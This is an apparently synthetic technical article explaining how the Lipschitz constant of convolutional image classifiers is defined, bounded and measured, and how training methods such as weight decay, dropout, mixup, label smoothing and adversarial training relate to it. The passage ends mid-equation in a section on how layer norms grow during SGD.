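# How dropout, weight decay, mixup, label smoothing and adversarial training change the Lipschitz constants of convolutional networks

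## What are a network's Lipschitz constant and the five training methods?

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify the distance between two inputs. For a neural network that classifies images, it limits how much the class scores can change when the image changes slightly. The constant drew attention after 2013, when researchers found that changes too small for people to notice could make accurate image classifiers give wrong answers. Weight decay, dropout, mixup, label smoothing and adversarial training are standard techniques for training such classifiers. Each changes the trained network and so may change its Lipschitz constant, although none was designed to lower it.

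### The constant and its local version

Let $f$ map an input, here the list of an image's pixel values, to a list of outputs. Choose a norm, that is, a measure of length, for each side. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the general condition

$$\|f(u)-f(v)\|_q \le L\,\|u-v\|_p \quad \text{for all inputs } u, v,$$

and the Lipschitz constant is the smallest $L$ that satisfies it. The letters $p$ and $q$ name the norms. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length; the L∞ norm is the largest absolute entry. The choice matters a good deal for images. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, and adding 0.01 to every one of them produces a change of size 0.01 in L∞ but about 0.55 in L2. A constant for one norm therefore tells little about the constant for another. Below, both norms are L2 unless the text names a different one.

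The local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity with $u$ and $v$ restricted to a region, usually a ball of radius $R$ around a given image. It never exceeds the global constant and may be far smaller, because the global constant depends on the worst pair of inputs anywhere, including pixel arrays that look nothing like photographs. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) argues for local constants partly on the grounds that a standard bound on the global constant grows exponentially with the network's depth, while the gradients near a given input may be much smaller.

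For a differentiable network, derivatives give the constant directly. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input at the point $x$. Its spectral norm, which equals its largest singular value, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. On a convex domain,

$$L = \sup_x \|J(x)\|_2 .$$

This $L$ is large enough because, along the straight line from $u$ to $v$, the output changes at a rate equal to the Jacobian times the direction of travel, so the total change cannot exceed the largest Jacobian norm on the line times the distance. Convexity keeps the line inside the domain. No smaller $L$ would do, because a tiny step from $x$ along the most-stretched direction magnifies distance by almost exactly $\|J(x)\|_2$. If the supremum runs over a ball only, the formula gives the local constant. Most image classifiers have kinks where no derivative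 exists. At these points, Luo and colleagues use the Clarke generalised gradient, which collects the limits of the gradients at nearby smooth points.

### The classifier

A convolutional classifier passes an image through a stack of layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each output is a weighted sum of the values in one patch. This operation is linear, so *Parseval Networks* (2017) treats it as unfolding the input into patches and then multiplying by a matrix. The nonlinear steps between the linear layers include ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and pooling, which can keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Many networks also use batch normalisation, which after training multiplies each channel by one fixed number and adds another. Research in this area often uses two datasets, CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images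 in ten classes, and ImageNet, whose usual version has about 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes.

The last layer produces one raw score $z_k$, called a logit, for each of the $K$ classes, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. Here, a classifier's Jacobian and Lipschitz constant are those of the map from pixels to logits.

Softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which serve as probabilities:

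$$p(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i}} .$$

Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so it never changes the predicted class. Luo and colleagues give its Lipschitz constant as 1/2, correcting a value of 1 in earlier work, so the probabilities can move at most half as far as the logits.

The usual training loss is cross-entropy, $\ell = -\sum_k q(k)\log p(k)$. The target $q$ is 1 for the correct class $y$ and 0 for the others, so the loss reduces to $-\log p(y)$. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of this loss on a small batch of images and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) points out that no finite set of logits brings the loss to zero. The loss approaches zero only as the gap between the correct logit and the others grows without bound, so minimizing it always favors a larger gap.

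Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first linked layer norms to small harmful changes in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used the name "adversarial examples" for images that a network misclassifies after a barely perceptible, deliberately chosen change. To explain these examples, they gave each layer $k$ its own Lipschitz constant $L_k$. ReLU and max-pooling never increase distances, so for a linear layer followed by a ReLU, $L_k$ is at most the spectral norm of the layer's matrix. Because the layers act in sequence, the product of the $L_k$ is an upper bound on the whole network's constant. Szegedy and colleagues noted that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds don't prove that any exist. They also suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, which none of the five methods below does.

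### The five methods

Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the loss:

$$\ell + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i^2 .$$

The penalty contributes $\lambda w_i$ to the gradient, so a plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies each weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ before adding the correction from the data, which is why the method is called weight decay. Conventions for the penalty differ. Szegedy and colleagues, for example, divided a similar sum by the number of units in the layer. Usual values of $\lambda$ for convolutional networks include $10^{-4}$ and $5\times10^{-4}$, which *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) compared on CIFAR-10. The penalty is meant to keep the weights from growing too large and so limit overfitting, in which a network fits its training images closely but does worse on new ones.

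Dropout switches off a random selection of units each time the network processes a training image. If $h_i$ is the output of unit $i$, the next layer receives

$$\tilde h_i = m_i h_i, \qquad m_i = 0 \text{ with probability } p, \text{ otherwise } 1 .$$

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, dropped each hidden unit with probability $p = 0.5$ and, in some networks, also dropped 20% of the input pixels. At test time they kept every unit on and multiplied the outgoing weights by $1-p$ to compensate. A dropout network's Lipschitz constant normally refers to this complete, non-random version. Dropout was meant to reduce overfitting by preventing units from becoming useful only in combination with particular other units, and Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) gave the same reason in *Dropout*. In 2012, Hinton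 and colleagues also replaced the usual weight penalty with a hard cap on the length of each hidden unit's incoming weight vector. The cap itself restrains the weights, so a Lipschitz measurement on a network trained this way would mix the effects of dropout and the cap.

Mixup, from the paper by Zhang and colleagues, trains the network on blends of images. It draws two training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$ at random, with each label written as a list of $K$ numbers that has a 1 in the correct place and zeros elsewhere, and forms

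$$\tilde x = t\,x_i + (1-t)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde y = t\,y_i + (1-t)\,y_j, \qquad t \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the mixing. Zhang and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ on CIFAR, which makes every mixing weight $t$ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and found values from 0.1 to 0.4 suitable for ImageNet. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, mixup approaches ordinary training. They wanted to reduce memorisation of the training set and sensitivity to adversarial examples by encouraging the network to behave linearly between training images. Reducing this sensitivity is close to aiming for a smaller Lipschitz constant, and Zhang and colleagues describe mixup as penalising the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, along the directions that lead to other training images. But mixup neither computes nor bounds a Lipschitz constant, and those directions are a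 small subset of the ways an image can change.

Label smoothing leaves the images alone and softens the targets. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* introduced it with the formula

$$q'(k) = (1-\varepsilon)\,q(k) + \frac{\varepsilon}{K},$$

and used $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on ImageNet, still the customary value. With ten classes, the correct class then has a target of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The loss no longer rewards an unlimited lead for the correct logit: it is lowest when the lead equals $\ln(0.91/0.01)$, about 4.5. The stated purpose was to counter overfitting and excessive confidence.

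Adversarial training replaces each training image with a version altered to raise the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates it as a min-max, or saddle-point, problem,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

in which $\theta$ stands for the weights and $r$ for the largest change allowed. The inner problem looks for the most damaging change $\delta$, and the outer one adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that change. For the inner problem, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes one step, $\delta = r\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$. If the loss were linear in the input, no other change within an L∞ limit of $r$ would raise it more. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and after each one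 moves the image back inside the permitted region; *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) identifies it as the attack on which the min-max paper focused. A common radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L∞, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For continuously differentiable functions, Danskin's theorem guarantees that the gradient at the inner maximum gives a downhill direction for the outer problem. ReLU networks do not meet that condition, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so in practice the theorem is a guide and not a guarantee. The purpose is correct classification under attack. A lower Lipschitz constant may come with it, but the objective does not mention one.

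### Margin, certified radius and calibration

Whether a small change to an image can alter the predicted class depends on the Lipschitz constant and also on how far ahead the correct class was to begin with. The logit margin measures that lead:

$$M = z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i .$$

It is positive when the network classifies the image correctly. Now suppose that someone adds a change $\delta$ to the image. The list of logits, taken as a vector, moves by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. The margin suffers most if the correct logit falls by some amount $a$ while a rival rises by $b$, and the limit on the total movement requires $a^2+b^2 \le L^2\|\delta\|_2^2$. The loss of margin, $a+b$, is greatest when $a$ and $b$ are equal, and then it comes to $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|_2$. A new rival may overtake the old one along the way, but the highest wrong logit cannot rise by more than the largest rise of any single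 wrong logit, so the limit holds. The predicted class therefore cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L} .$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius, a distance within which provably no change to the image can alter the predicted class. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proves the inequality in this form. With a margin of 5 and $L = 10$, the radius is $5/(1.414\times10)$, or about 0.35. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this change moves each value by about 0.006, less than two steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

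The proof still holds if an upper bound replaces $L$, but the certified radius is shorter. A local constant gives a longer radius, valid only within the ball where that constant applies. Both radii are conservative, so the nearest adversarial example may lie well beyond them. Tsuzuku and colleagues also turned the inequality into a training method, separate from the five above. They add $\sqrt2\,cL$ to every logit except the correct one before computing the loss, and re-estimate $L$ at each step, so that training favours margins wide enough to certify a chosen radius $c$.

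Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a specified attack of a given size, such as PGD with an L∞ radius of 8/255. Unlike a certified radius, it does not guarantee robustness to other attacks, because a stronger attack may find errors that a weaker one misses.

Calibration is agreement between a network's stated confidence, usually the largest softmax probability, and how often its predictions are right. Of all the predictions made with 80% confidence, a well-calibrated network gets 80% right. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

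$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\big| ,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. Suppose that 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and 54 of them are right, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.70 and 24 are right. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, and the ECE is $0.6\times0.05 + 0.4\times0.10 = 0.07$. No inequality like the one for the certified radius ties $L$ to this number. The Lipschitz constant limits how predictions differ from one image to another, and the ECE depends on how often they are correct.

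*Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) states the common expectation that a smaller Lipschitz constant improves robustness. The radius formula supports this expectation only if the margin does not shrink along with the constant. Two questions therefore need separate answers. Does each of the five methods lower the Lipschitz constant of a trained convolutional classifier? Where one does, does the lower constant produce the gains in robustness or calibration, or do they come from something else the method changes?

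## How is the constant measured, and what does a smaller value mean?

Nobody can compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a full-sized image classifier. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Studies therefore report upper or lower bounds on the constant. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) tracked three such bounds together.

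### Three proxies

The spectral-norm product is the upper bound that Szegedy and colleagues used, the spectral norms of all the layers multiplied together. The sampled Jacobian maximum comes from a finite set $S$ of images, often the training set: compute the Jacobian at each image and keep the largest norm. The average Jacobian norm is the mean over the same images. For a plain chain of layers with weight matrices $W_k$ and ReLUs in between, the proxies and the true constant always stand in this order:

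$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\|J(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \max_{x\in S}\|J(x)\|_2 \;\le\; L \;\le\; \prod_k \|W_k\|_2 .$$

A product of 20 proves that $L$ is at most 20, but it gives no lower limit on $L$. A network with a product of a million may therefore have a smaller true constant than one with a product of a hundred thousand. A sampled maximum of 20 proves that $L$ is at least 20, but even a very low sampled maximum can't prove that $L$ is small.

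The average Jacobian norm describes typical images, and it can fall while the maximum rises. Suppose one network has a norm of 1 at 99% of the images and 100 at the rest, while another has a norm of 3 everywhere. The first network has a lower average (1.99 versus 3) but a higher maximum (100 versus 3). Khromov and Singh warn that the average alone cannot support claims about the Lipschitz constant.

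Dividing the distance between the network's outputs for two images by the distance between the images also gives a lower bound. This method doesn't need derivatives, but its bound is usually weaker than the one they give. In a small fully connected network that Khromov and Singh trained, the largest ratio for any pair tested was 8.8 at a point where the sampled Jacobian maximum was 19.4.

### How loose is the product?

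A function of one number is enough to show how the product can go wrong:

$$f(x) = \text{relu}(x) - \text{relu}(-x) = x .$$

The function $f(x)=x$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it with a first layer that turns $x$ into the pair $(x, -x)$ and a last layer that subtracts the second entry from the first. Each layer has spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of the norms is 2. The product is larger than the constant because the two layers never stretch by $\sqrt2$ together. Away from zero, the ReLU blocks one of the two entries, and the last layer can stretch by $\sqrt2$ only when both entries change, in opposite directions. Fifty such blocks in a row still compute $f(x)=x$, with a constant of 1, but their product is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. The sampled Jacobian maximum is exactly 1 for both one block and fifty.

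Real networks have similar or larger gaps. Khromov and Singh trained ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet three times and compared the proxies on 200,000 training images. The product exceeded the sampled maximum by about 40 orders of magnitude. It was already around $10^{27}$ before training. ResNet50 is a residual network, made of blocks that add their input to their output. In *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) bound the constant of each such block by 1 plus the product inside the block. Every block's factor is therefore at least 1, so the bound can only grow with depth.

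The sampled maximum and the product can differ by 40 orders of magnitude. To find out which is closer to the true constant, Khromov and Singh built a toy problem small enough to search thoroughly. It had 45 points in a plane, in three overlapping classes, and a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The sampled maximum over the 45 points was 135.8 and the product was 389.1. A dense grid of a million points gave 144.2, only 6% above the sampled maximum. The Jacobian was largest near the boundaries between classes, and some training points lay close to these boundaries.

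Each ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, too many to search the whole space in this way, so they looked for inputs near the data with larger Jacobian norms. They took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest norms in a pretrained ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, and averaged them in pairs. The norms at these blends were higher than at ordinary images, but less than twice as high. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, they used a PGD attack to move the training images by up to 0.5 in L2 distance. This changed the sampled maximum by no more than about 6% across six small convolutional networks, and lowered it in three of them.

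This is good evidence that the sampled maximum tracks what Khromov and Singh call the effective Lipschitz constant, the largest Jacobian norm over realistic images and their surroundings. It is not evidence about the worst case, because all the searches stayed close to the data and failing to find a steeper point doesn't rule one out. Even the grid estimate in the toy problem is only a lower bound. The ResNet18 result also applies to ResNet50 only by analogy.

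The sampled maximum still seems the more useful of the two bounds for comparing training methods. The product can miss real changes. When Khromov and Singh added the sampled maximum to the loss as a penalty, a small network's test loss improved while its product hardly changed. But comparing sampled maxima is fair only if the points in $S$ represent each network equally well. A method that flattens the network specifically around its training images could lower the sampled maximum much more than the true constant. Measuring on test images, or on points between images, partly protects against this.

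The measured constant also depends on which images are sampled. Computing the Jacobian at every ImageNet training image takes almost as much computation as training the network, so Khromov and Singh used subsets. For ResNet18, the maximum over random subsets of 200,000 images averaged 249, about 10.5% below the value for the full training set, with a standard deviation of 21. A 10% difference between two networks measured on different random subsets could therefore be due to chance.

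### Getting the layer norms right

Even the product is easy to miscalculate for convolutional networks. Each layer's factor should be the spectral norm of the full convolution $W$, which acts on all the overlapping patches of the image at once. Gouk and colleagues criticise two earlier studies for instead using the spectral norm of a matrix $U$, made by reshaping the kernel, the convolution's small array of weights, so that it has one row for each output channel. $U$ describes only what happens to a single patch.

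Take a 3 by 3 filter with every weight equal to 1/9, which replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood. As a row of nine numbers it has length 1/3. But the filter leaves an image of uniform brightness unchanged away from the edges, so the convolution's norm is essentially 1. More generally, for a $k$ by $k$ kernel that moves one pixel at a time,

$$\|U\|_2 \le \|W\|_2 \le k\,\|U\|_2 .$$

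The left side holds because an image that is zero outside one patch can already be stretched by a factor of $\|U\|_2$. The right side holds because each pixel appears in at most $k^2$ patches, so the patches together have at most $k$ times the length of the image. The reshaped norm is therefore either exact or too small. With twenty 3 by 3 layers, the resulting "upper bound" could be too small by a factor of up to $3^{20}$, about 3.5 billion.

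Writing out $W$ in full would take far too much memory, so Gouk and colleagues use the power method. They start with a random input, pass it forward through the convolution and back through the transposed convolution, and repeat. The input gradually turns towards the direction that the layer stretches most, and $\|Wx\|_2/\|x\|_2$ approaches the spectral norm from below. Stopping early therefore gives too small a value, and convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are close together. Underestimating each norm by 2% in a 50-layer network would lower their product by nearly two-thirds. The L∞ norm of a convolution can be computed without iteration by summing the absolute values of all the weights that feed each output channel and taking the largest sum.

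Batch normalisation needs care as well. During training it rescales each channel using statistics of the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the others. The fixed step that remains after training uses a stored mean $\mu_i$ and variance $v_i$ for each channel $i$:

$$h_i \mapsto \frac{\gamma_i}{\sqrt{v_i}}\,(h_i-\mu_i)+\beta_i ,$$

where $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ are learned numbers. (In practice a tiny constant added to $v_i$ prevents division by zero.) Gouk and colleagues give the Lipschitz constant of this step as the largest $|\gamma_i|/\sqrt{v_i}$, and Khromov and Singh likewise count it as a layer of its own. Where the normalisation directly follows a convolution, folding the two together gives a better bound: multiply the weights of each output channel by $\gamma_i/\sqrt{v_i}$ and take the norm of the result. Suppose a layer stretches one channel by 10 and another by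 1, and the normalisation then multiplies them by 0.1 and 1. The separate norms are 10 and 1, with a product of 10, but the folded layer has norm 1.

A kernel's norm is almost uninformative about the network if the normalisation is left out. If every weight in a convolution halves, the variance of its output falls to a quarter, $\gamma_i/\sqrt{v_i}$ doubles once the stored statistics update, and the folded layer is the same as before. A study that reports only raw kernel norms for a network with batch normalisation may therefore find a large drop even though the function has not changed.

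### Tighter bounds and the networks they reach

There are tighter upper bounds than the product. Most of the recent ones build on LipSDP, a 2019 method that uses the fact that the slope of a ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. It assigns an adjustable non-negative number to each neuron. Any choice of these numbers that satisfies a certain matrix inequality gives a valid bound, and an optimiser searches for the choice that gives the smallest one. The matrix grows with the depth of the network, so the search soon takes too much computation.

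ECLipsE, from 2024, splits the large problem into a sequence of small ones, one per layer. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth, and its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. A quicker version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses explicit formulas instead of an optimiser. In *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Syed and Hu show that the spectral-norm product and ECLipsE-Fast are both LipSDP with particular choices of its adjustable numbers. They derive further choices that also need no optimiser, and combine them to get tighter bounds than ECLipsE-Fast.

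These methods would not help with the fifty blocks above. Their bounds hold for every activation with slopes between 0 and 1, including the identity function. With the identity in place of ReLU, one block computes $x-(-x)=2x$ and fifty compute $2^{50}x$. So LipSDP cannot give a bound below $2^{50}$, although the network's true constant is 1.

A local bound can be tighter. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, take a ball around one input and compute, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron can take. A ReLU whose input stays positive throughout the ball has a slope of 1, and one whose input stays negative has a slope of 0. For the fifty blocks, on an interval that excludes zero, this fixes every slope and lowers the bound to 1. Xu and Sivaranjani report that for very small balls their bound approaches the Jacobian norm at the centre. They tested it on random fully connected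 networks of 30 to 70 layers with 60 to 120 neurons each, and on networks trained on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits.

Standard image classifiers are much larger than this. A single convolutional layer with 64 channels produces 65,536 values on a CIFAR-10 image. Exact methods are even more limited. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes LipMIP, which is exact for ReLU networks on bounded regions, as needing considerably more computation than the layer-by-layer norms. It describes CLEVER, which extrapolates from sampled gradients to a likely local maximum, as scalable and often tight but without any guarantee. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) reports results on ImageNet, but its method constrains a network during training and does not measure one already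 trained in the ordinary way. The three simple proxies therefore remain the usual choice for networks of practical size.

### Why a smaller constant may mean nothing

Suppose we had the exact constant. Multiply all the logits of a trained network by a positive number $c$, which requires only a change to the last layer. Every distance between outputs grows by the factor $c$, so the constant becomes $cL$. Each margin becomes $cM$. The largest logit stays the largest, so the network makes the same prediction for every possible image, and the nearest adversarial example to each image is exactly where it was. The certified radius agrees:

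$$\frac{cM}{\sqrt2\,cL} = \frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L} .$$

Rescaling the logits can therefore give a network any positive Lipschitz constant without changing its robustness. (Temperature scaling, a common way to correct a network's confidence, is this operation with $c=1/T$.) The ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant, $M/L$, is the quantity to compare for robustness. The earlier example, with $L=10$ and a margin of 5, had a certified radius of 0.35. A network with $L=1$ and a margin of 0.25 has a constant ten times smaller but a certified radius of only 0.18.

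Khromov and Singh faced this trade-off when they capped the spectral-norm product of small networks. To let the capped networks still fit the data, they multiplied the logits by 10 where the cap was 10 and by 40 where it was 1. The Lipschitz bounds on the scaled logits were therefore 100 and 40, a 2.5-fold difference compared with the tenfold difference between the caps.

The ratio is still a valid certificate when the spectral-norm product replaces $L$, but for deep networks it is often too small to be useful. Replacing $L$ with a sampled maximum gives only an estimate, which may be too optimistic.

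The ratio is still ambiguous, because adding the same quantity to every logit, such as 100 times the image's average brightness, can raise $L$ a great deal without changing any margin, prediction or probability. The Lipschitz constant of the difference between two logits, $z_y - z_i$, does not change, so it is the better denominator where a study reports it. The constant also depends on the scale of the input. Gouk and colleagues rescale CIFAR-10 pixels to run from −1 to 1, which doubles all distances between images compared with a range from 0 to 1, so the same classifier has half the constant.

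### Logits or probabilities?

Some studies measure the Jacobian after softmax. By the chain rule, it is

$$\big(\text{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)\,J(x),$$

where $p$ is the list of probabilities and $\text{diag}(p)$ the matrix with $p$ on its diagonal. When the network is nearly certain, $p$ is close to 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, and the first factor almost vanishes. The probabilities then barely respond to a small change in the image, however strongly the logits do.

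Multiplying the logits by $c$ can make the probabilities more or less sensitive to the input, depending on the margin. With two classes and a margin $m$, the probability of the correct class is $p = 1/(1+e^{-cm})$, and its slope with respect to $m$ is $c\,p(1-p)$. At an image with $m=5$, increasing $c$ from 1 to 2 reduces this slope from 0.0066 to 0.00009, a factor of about 73. At the decision boundary, where $m=0$, the same change doubles the slope from 0.25 to 0.5. If most images have wide margins, the average Jacobian norm of the probabilities falls while the Lipschitz constant of the logits doubles, even though the predicted classes don't change.

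Khromov and Singh tested a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, trained with cross-entropy on MNIST1D, a set of short one-dimensional signals. Applying softmax to its outputs made the largest Jacobian norm over the sampled inputs much smaller, although the weights were the same. A low value measured on probabilities may therefore reflect high confidence at the sampled inputs, and it is not comparable with a value measured on logits.

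## How does the constant change during training, with and without these methods?

Ordinary training raises a network's Lipschitz constant, usually by a large factor, so the five methods act on a constant that is already rising. A network trained with one of them may have a lower constant than a plain network because the method made the network smoother, or only because the constant had not risen as far when training stopped.

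### Growth in ordinary training

Khromov and Singh tracked their three proxies for the Lipschitz constant through long training runs without dropout, weight decay or any other explicit regulariser. They trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST1D signals of 40 numbers each, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and the cross-entropy loss. With 256 hidden units, the sampled Jacobian maximum grew 63-fold and the spectral-norm product 66-fold. With 65,536 units, the sampled maximum grew 40-fold but the product only 10-fold. The sampled maximum can never exceed the product, so the wide network's product must have started at least four times as high as its sampled maximum.

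In one run of the smaller network, the sampled maximum was 0.37 before training, 1.3 after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set), 9.9 after 10,000 and 19.4 after 50,000. In Khromov and Singh's fit, it rose roughly as the 0.46th power of training time from epoch 2,500 onwards, so each doubling of the time multiplied it by about 1.4. They write that the growth seems to saturate, but their fit suggests that it continues, because a curve of this kind has no upper limit even though it looks flat on an ordinary plot.

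The starting weights do not determine the final Lipschitz constant. Some theories of very wide networks assume that training changes the network's function only linearly in its weights. Khromov and Singh estimated that the sampled maximum in the 256-unit network could reach about 5 under this assumption, but the actual value was 24. Limited compute restricted their estimate to 470 of the training points. The effect of depth shows more clearly how much training matters. Doubling the depth of a small fully connected network divided the sampled maximum by almost six before training, but multiplied it by about four after training.

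Khromov and Singh also trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with finer classes, which they grouped into 20. All three proxies rose with the number of channels until the network had about as many weights as there were training images, then fell as the number of channels increased further. A result from a very narrow network may therefore not carry over to the large ones in common use.

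The largest convolutional network in these experiments was a ResNet50 that Khromov and Singh trained on ImageNet with a weight decay of $10^{-4}$, so even the baseline used one of the five methods. Even so, their fitted curves imply that over the last 30 of the 90 epochs, the sampled maximum rose by about 22% and the average Jacobian norm by almost the same amount, while the product rose nearly 20-fold. The 20-fold figure is rough because the product followed its fitted curve less closely, but the contrast is far too large for the fit to explain. Anyone who tracked only the product would conclude that the network was rapidly becoming more sensitive late in training, although its measured sensitivity at real images changed much less.

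Optimisers can need very different numbers of epochs to train a network, which complicates comparisons of the Lipschitz constant. On MNIST1D, Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately, brought the gradient of the loss close to zero within about 1,100 epochs, while SGD took about 83,000. Khromov and Singh therefore compared the two both at equal epochs and with each stopped at its own end point. At epoch 1,100, the SGD network's Lipschitz constant had barely begun to rise, so comparing only then would have made SGD look much better at limiting the constant than it is. Dropout, mixup and adversarial training make the training images harder to fit, so a comparison after a fixed number of epochs can also overstate how well they limit it.

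### Why the logits keep moving apart

Cross-entropy supplies part of the reason for the growth, because it always favours a larger gap between the correct logit and the others. Its derivative with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p(k) - q(k),$$

the predicted probability minus the target. For the correct class this is $p(y)-1$, which is negative for any finite logits, even at images that the network already classifies correctly. With two classes, a margin of 5 leaves a loss of 0.0067 and a margin of 10 leaves 0.000045, so the reward for a wider margin shrinks quickly. In a ReLU network without bias terms, there is always an easy way to collect it: once every training image is on the right side, multiplying all the weights by a number slightly above 1 enlarges every margin.

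Wider margins force the Lipschitz constant up. Take two training images of different classes, $a$ and $b$, at a distance $d$ from each other, and suppose the network classifies each with a margin of at least $M$. Between the first image and the second, the difference $z_a - z_b$ must fall from at least $M$ to at most $-M$. A change of $2M$ in the difference between two logits requires the list of logits to move by at least $\sqrt2 M$, so

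$$L \ge \frac{\sqrt2\,M}{d} .$$

This follows from the certified-radius formula, because the certified balls around two images with different predictions cannot overlap. If the distance $d$ between the images is 8, margins of 5 require a constant of at least 0.88, and margins of 10 require at least 1.77.

Squared error penalises the squared distance between the outputs and the targets 0 and 1, so a network that fits its targets exactly has margins of 1 and cannot lower its loss by widening them. Khromov and Singh still report similar growth in the Lipschitz constant with squared error, which means cross-entropy cannot be the only cause. The sizes of the increases are not directly comparable, because the squared-error runs used a smaller learning rate and a slightly different final activation. A freshly initialised network is nearly flat around the data and has to steepen to separate the classes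 under either loss. With cross-entropy, further steepening continues to lower the loss after the classes are separated.

If the constant grows only because the logits get larger, $M/L$ stays the same. A 63-fold increase in the sampled maximum therefore does not mean that adversarial examples are 63 times closer.

### A model of how the layer norms move

In *Optimization-Induced Dynamics of Lipschitz Continuity in Neural Networks*, Luo, McDermott and colleagues (2025) use the individual training steps to model how the spectral-norm product grows. The model is also in a chapter of Luo's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*.

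Let $W$ be the weight matrix of a single layer and $\sigma$ its spectral norm. Let $v$ be the unit vector in the input direction that the layer stretches most, and $u$ the unit vector in the output direction to which it sends $v$. If a training step changes the matrix by a small amount $\Delta W$, the norm changes by approximately $u^\top \Delta W\, v$. To first order, only the part of the step along this pair of directions affects the norm, so a step could alter thousands of weights and leave the norm almost unchanged.

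An SGD step moves the weights against the gradient of the loss on one batch. That gradient is $G$, the average gradient over the whole training set, plus noise that depends on which images are in the batch. The step changes the norm in three ways.

The average gradient produces a drift. As a fraction of the current norm, its rate is

$$\mu = -\frac{u^\top G\, v}{\sigma} .$$

The drift is positive whenever stretching the top direction slightly would lower the loss. It can also be negative. In some runs, Luo and colleagues saw the product both rise and fall within the first 50 steps.

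The noise along the top directions produces random fluctuations that average to zero, so they make the outcome of a single run less certain without favouring growth or decline. Their variance is inversely proportional to the batch size. Luo and colleagues tested five random orders of the batches and found that the order had a negligible effect on the product. They used the same initial weights each time, so the test does not show how much the outcome varies with the initialisation.

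Noise in the other directions has an effect that does not average out: it pushes the norm steadily upwards. A small example shows why. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

has spectral norm 1. Put $+0.1$ in its top right corner and the norm becomes 1.022. Put $-0.1$ there instead and the norm is again 1.022. The noise has an average of zero, but the norm rises either way, because the spectral norm is a convex function of the matrix. If the lower right entry is 0 and not 0.9, the same disturbance raises the norm only to 1.005. The push is therefore stronger in layers whose largest singular values lie close together. Luo and colleagues write its rate as

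$$\kappa = \frac{\eta}{2\sigma}\,\langle H, \Sigma\rangle \ge 0 ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the batch gradient and $H$ holds the second derivatives of the norm with respect to the weights. The angle brackets mean that matching entries are multiplied and the results added up.

For the whole network, the logarithm of the product is the sum of the logarithms of the layer norms, so the rates add. If $K(t)$ is the product at time $t$, with time counted as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, its expected value is

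$$\mathbb{E}[K(t)] = K(0)\,\exp\!\left(\int_0^t \big(\mu(s)+\kappa(s)\big)\,ds\right),$$

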